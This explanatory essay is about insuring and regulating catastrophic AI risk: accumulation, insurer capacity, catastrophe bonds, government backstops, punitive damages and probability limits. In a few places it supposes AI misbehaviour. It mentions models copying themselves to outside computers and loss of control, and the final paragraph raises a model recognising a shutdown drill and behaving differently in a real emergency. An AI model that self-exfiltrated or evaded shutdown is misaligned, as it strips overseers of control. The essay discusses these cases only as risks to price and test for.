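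Losses may accumulate less than the 80% figure suggests, because each provider runs several kinds of model that fail in different ways, developers patch problems quickly, and most firms that build AI products keep another provider's model ready as a backup. But a backup helps much less when the main model keeps running and gives wrong answers than when it goes offline, because the firm won't switch until someone notices the errors.

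*Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that accumulation from AI is low for now, or at least manageable through exclusions, but expects this to change quickly. Insurers currently control it by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars and excluding failures at the model provider. If 400 of an insurer's customers use one model, a bad update that costs each of them $1 million would cost the insurer $400 million. To cap its loss at $100 million, the insurer could cut its limit to $250,000 per customer or accept only 100 customers per model. An exclusion would save it the whole $400 million, but the customers would bear the loss. To apply the exclusion, the insurer would need detailed logs to prove that the provider's model was at fault, rather than the software each customer built around it.

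An insurer can miss accumulation by checking each type of policy separately. In a study described in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026), the broker WTW warns that one AI failure could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on several types of policy at once. The 400 customers might claim on their cyber policies while their shareholders sue the directors, and different departments of the insurer would handle the two sets of claims.

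### What cyber catastrophe models rest on

Cyber insurers have worked on accumulation for longer. A typical model maps which customers depend on which suppliers, then adds a scenario, such as a long outage at a cloud company.

In this invented example, an insurer has 10,000 customers, and 30% of them depend on one cloud company. An outage costs each of these customers $50,000 a day, and their policies pay after the first 12 hours. A two-day outage then costs the insurer:

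3,000 × 1.5 × $50,000 = $225 million

A ten-day outage would cost the insurer $1.4 billion. The insurer can count the 3,000 customers and has some evidence about the daily cost, but it must rely mostly on judgment to estimate how long the worst outage could last and how often one might happen.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects estimates of what a cyber catastrophe would cost. These are five of them:

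| Year | What the estimate counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | US economic losses over five years, in chosen scenarios | $1,024 billion |
| 2018 | Economic losses in the world's financial sector, once in 100 years | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | US insured losses, in chosen scenarios | $23.8 billion |
| 2023 | US economic losses over five years, in chosen scenarios | $1,100 billion |
| 2023 | US insured losses, once in 250 years | $30 billion |

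The largest estimate is 37 times the smaller of the two that cover only 2023, though much of the gap arises because the estimates count different losses. Insured losses exclude everything that policies don't pay for, while five years of economic losses include the slowdown that follows the attack. The paper suggests that, after allowing for such differences, the estimates may agree to within a factor of ten. The "chosen scenarios" also have no probabilities attached, so although they show how bad an attack on the power grid might be, for example, an actuary can't place them on a loss exceedance curve.

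No cyber event has come close to these figures. NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses in 2017. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and caused between $400 million and $1.5 billion in insured losses. The once-in-250-years estimate relies on extrapolation because it is ten times NotPetya's insured losses.

The paper argues that insurers have priced cyber catastrophes fairly well, citing the industry's loss ratio of only 32.4% in the year of NotPetya. That is weak evidence because Merck's large claim was on its property insurance and wouldn't have raised the loss ratio for cyber policies.

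A similar model for AI would need data on what share of agents depend on the same AI models, cloud companies or data sources. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that nobody tracks this systematically. The modeller would also have to replace the length of an outage with the time it takes someone to notice that an AI model is giving bad answers. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but a subtle fault in medical or financial advice could go unnoticed for months.

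### How much can private insurers cover?

At this scale, AI risk doesn't meet several of the usual criteria for insurability, but insurers still sell some cover. After talking to insurers, Cristian Trout of AIUC estimated in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a leading developer might find a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects supply to run out somewhere above $500 million and well below $2 billion.

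At 8% of the limit, a $500 million policy would cost $40 million a year. An insurer aiming for a 60% loss ratio would charge that much if it expected to pay the full limit about once every 21 years. Insurers may not believe a catastrophe is that likely. Much of the price probably covers the cost of capital and a margin for uncertainty.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic, claiming that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. This is compatible with the $500 million estimate, which is for one developer, whereas the tens of billions would be spread across many insurers and policies. The two estimates aren't independent, though. Trout is also the lead author of the later report, and AIUC sells AI insurance.

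Trout finds that insurers do reasonably well with new catastrophic dangers they have thought of, even when data is poor, and very badly with those they haven't. Nuclear insurers hired engineers to inspect plants, and by the 1970s they were reportedly rating the risk of incidents with remarkable accuracy, though very few serious accidents have happened to test those ratings. But insurers had not seriously considered an attack like 9/11, or a pandemic that closed businesses for months. Insurers can inspect, limit or exclude a danger once they have thought of it, and people have discussed many of the possible AI catastrophes at length.

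Anthropic has warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). The warning appears in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, which US law requires to list the risks to investors. The list takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*) and includes possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

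The warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is, because companies list even unlikely risks, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue. But the filing doesn't necessarily exaggerate. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

The filing is better evidence about insurance. Anthropic has already had to rely on its insurance, which didn't pay for all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic has also made some uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses. If one model fault triggered many of these promises at once, Anthropic would have its own accumulation problem.

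Anthropic could pay for a much larger loss than its insurers could. Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion, though it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A $1 trillion loss would exhaust the company's money and any insurance it could buy, so private insurance can cover only a limited layer of the losses from an AI catastrophe.

### Compulsory cover and industry pools

Governments could require developers to buy more cover. Trout proposes a mandate for only the few leading developers, with at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes. Developers couldn't satisfy it through a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures. Trout warns against a broad mandate with limits of about $100 million. Under such a mandate, insurers would probably exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives.

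A $2 billion payout would cover only 2% of a $100 billion disaster, so the case for the mandate depends on preventing disasters. An insurer with $2 billion at stake has a reason to study how one might happen and insist on safeguards. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell which developers are safer. Trout replies that insurers could still discourage developers from expanding too fast by charging more for larger operations. A more basic objection is that the mandate would amount to a ban on developing leading models if no insurer offered the cover.

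Trout proposes addressing this with a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. US nuclear plant operators own one called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If five AI developers each put in $2 billion, the pool would have $10 billion, and an accident at one would cost the other four up to $8 billion. The developers would so have good reason to inspect each other, and enough expertise to do it well. If they refused to form a mutual, the government could make insurance companies cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

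However, five members is a very small pool, and because they build similar systems, a flaw that causes an accident at one developer may be present at the others. A mutual could also have a reason to keep safety standards low. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a mutual that covers the whole industry and raises its usual standard of care would make its own members easier to sue. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

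### Catastrophe bonds

Developers and insurers could also pass some risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money in a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which the trust uses to pay claims.

The interest also indicates how likely investors think a loss is. If a $100 million AI bond paid 6 percentage points more than a safe investment, investors would break even relative to the safe investment if the chance of a total loss were about 6% each year. Investors also want to be paid for taking the risk, so they probably think the chance is lower.

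The bond's price is an informed upper limit only if investors understand the risk, and AI developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Someone would still have to inspect the systems and explain the risk to investors. The bond also needs a clear trigger. "Insured losses above $10 billion" would work, but "loss of control over an AI" could lead to years of argument. Such bonds are expensive because the trust holds the full payout in advance. They provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

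### Government backstops

The argument for agreeing a government backstop in advance comes from 9/11. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money. About $56 billion of that was for lives and property, and most of the rest was lost economic activity. Insurers worsened that loss by abruptly withdrawing terrorism cover, which stopped major building projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. The report estimates that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers and customers panicked in the same way. That estimate draws on cyber scenarios like those above and is no more certain than they are.

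US law has two models for covering very large losses. For nuclear accidents, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, plant operators share about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Under the same arrangement, a $100 billion AI loss would leave the government with about $86.5 billion. For terrorism, the government created a backstop after 9/11 that brought insurers back into the market.

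Critics usually object that a backstop encourages carelessness, because someone else pays for the worst outcomes. Some evidence suggests that the terrorism programme has done this, since it is a plain subsidy. The nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit so far. Supporters argue that the government would have to rescue people after a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well agree terms beforehand and demand fees and safety measures in return.

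A fair fee still depends on how likely the loss is. If the $86.5 billion loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the fee should be $86.5 million, but if the chance is 1 in 100, it should be $865 million. A fee that is too low would subsidise the developers that take the most risk.

### Damages for near misses

The remedies so far spread the cost of a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for taking the risk, even when no catastrophe happens. Ordinary lawsuits can't do this, because nobody can sue over a disaster that didn't happen, and after a real one the developer couldn't pay the damages.

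Suppose a careless release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. In one such release out of ten, a smaller accident with the same cause leads to a successful lawsuit. If the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages each time, the developer expects to pay:

10% × $10 billion = $1 billion

This matches the expected harm, and the developer can afford it more easily than $1 trillion.

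The main difficulty is that a jury would have to estimate the 1 in 1,000 probability, and experts can disagree on that number by a factor of 100. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed about nine times the compensation. If the victims of the smaller accident lost $5 million, that would allow about $45 million in punitive damages. Developers would also have another reason to hide near misses, while insurers and researchers are asking them to report more. Some scholars want to limit punitive damages instead, because unpredictable awards make a developer harder to insure.

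### Why extinction has no useful price

All these remedies move money from people who are better off to people who have suffered a loss. If everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or be compensated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that no institution can insure against extinction, but argues that covering related risks may help prevent it. For example, a developer that pays a lower premium because its models can't copy themselves to outside computers has also removed one route to a much worse outcome.

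At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, roughly 700 times the world's yearly economic output. But that value per life is meant for small risks and doesn't mean much when applied to everyone at once. Including future generations would also make the total larger, by an amount that depends on how many people would otherwise have lived.

For a loss of $80 quadrillion, the amount of safety spending that is justified depends on very small probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance each year gives an expected loss of $80 billion a year, enough to justify a huge safety programme, while a one-in-a-billion chance gives $80 million, which a single company could spend. No test or historical record could distinguish between those two probabilities.

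Permanent loss of control raises a different problem, because people might survive but never regain power over their future, so the losses would never end. Suppose they are equivalent to $1 trillion every year. Economists add up an endless series of losses by discounting later years. The total then depends more on the discount rate than on anything known about AI. It is about $33 trillion at a rate of 3%, $100 trillion at 1%, and infinite at zero.

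Averages are a poor guide to losses that nobody recovers from. An insurer can accept a bad year because good years will make up for it. If a profitable technology had a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year, the average year might look excellent, but humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a century.

### Rules that don't use an average

**Limits on probability.** As in aviation, a regulator can cap the chance of a catastrophe without pricing it, and can make the cap stricter as the harm grows. The Netherlands has used a guideline for sites that handle dangerous chemicals under which the annual chance of killing at least ten people should be below 1 in 100,000. The limit is 100 times stricter for ten times as many deaths, so the annual chance of killing at least 100 people should be below 1 in 10 million.

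The main argument for a limit is that everyone can see what risk the regulator has accepted, and a developer can't use its profits to justify a higher one. One argument against it is that it also ignores real benefits, such as new medicines. Small risks also add up. If ten developers each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is about 5%. The worst problem is proving that a system meets the limit. Extending the Dutch rule to eight billion deaths would require an annual chance below about 1 in 60 sextillion (a 6 followed by 22 zeros), which nobody could ever demonstrate. A regulator would have to choose a limit that could be assessed with evidence, and then accept a much higher risk of extinction than the rule for chemical plants implies.

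A stricter, precautionary rule would forbid an activity that could plausibly cause irreversible harm until its developer shows that it is safe. Applying this rule doesn't require an exact probability of harm. It treats releasing a fatal technology as a worse mistake than delaying a safe one, because a delay loses some years of benefits but a society can't try again after a fatal release. Waiting also gives researchers time to learn more.

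Critics answer that people can imagine almost anything causing a catastrophe, so a rule based on possibility alone would forbid far too much. Delay can also lead to deaths, for example if AI would have found a cure sooner or helped to prevent a pandemic. A regulator could make the rule workable by applying it only when experts can describe a specific route to irreversible harm and tests show that models have some of the abilities that route requires.

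Precaution is also difficult for one company acting alone, because if it waits, a less careful developer may release a similar model first. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, but that the company warns investors this could weaken its competitive position. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow development by itself and thinks the whole industry would have to slow down.

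In a worst-case stress test, a regulator assumes that a disaster has begun and works out what would happen next, without estimating how likely the disaster is. Bank regulators do this when they test whether banks would survive a deep recession. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that risk modellers and financial regulators build similar scenarios for AI, with estimates of the losses and of the capital insurers would need. For example, a regulator might assume that the three main model providers all go offline for two weeks, then check which hospitals, banks and insurers could continue to operate.

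These tests can find weaknesses that people can fix without knowing how likely the scenario is. But they don't show how much a fix is worth, because they treat a once-in-a-decade outage and a once-in-a-million-years one alike. Organisations can also prepare for the tested scenario and neglect others, and a regulator under pressure may choose a scenario that everybody can pass.

Testing whether society would survive extinction is pointless, so the test has to examine an earlier stage. For example, a developer could check whether its staff can shut down every copy of a model within an hour, including copies on customers' systems. If they can't, the developer has found something to fix, but success is more reassuring about accidents and ordinary faults than about a model that can recognise the drill and behave differently in a real emergency.
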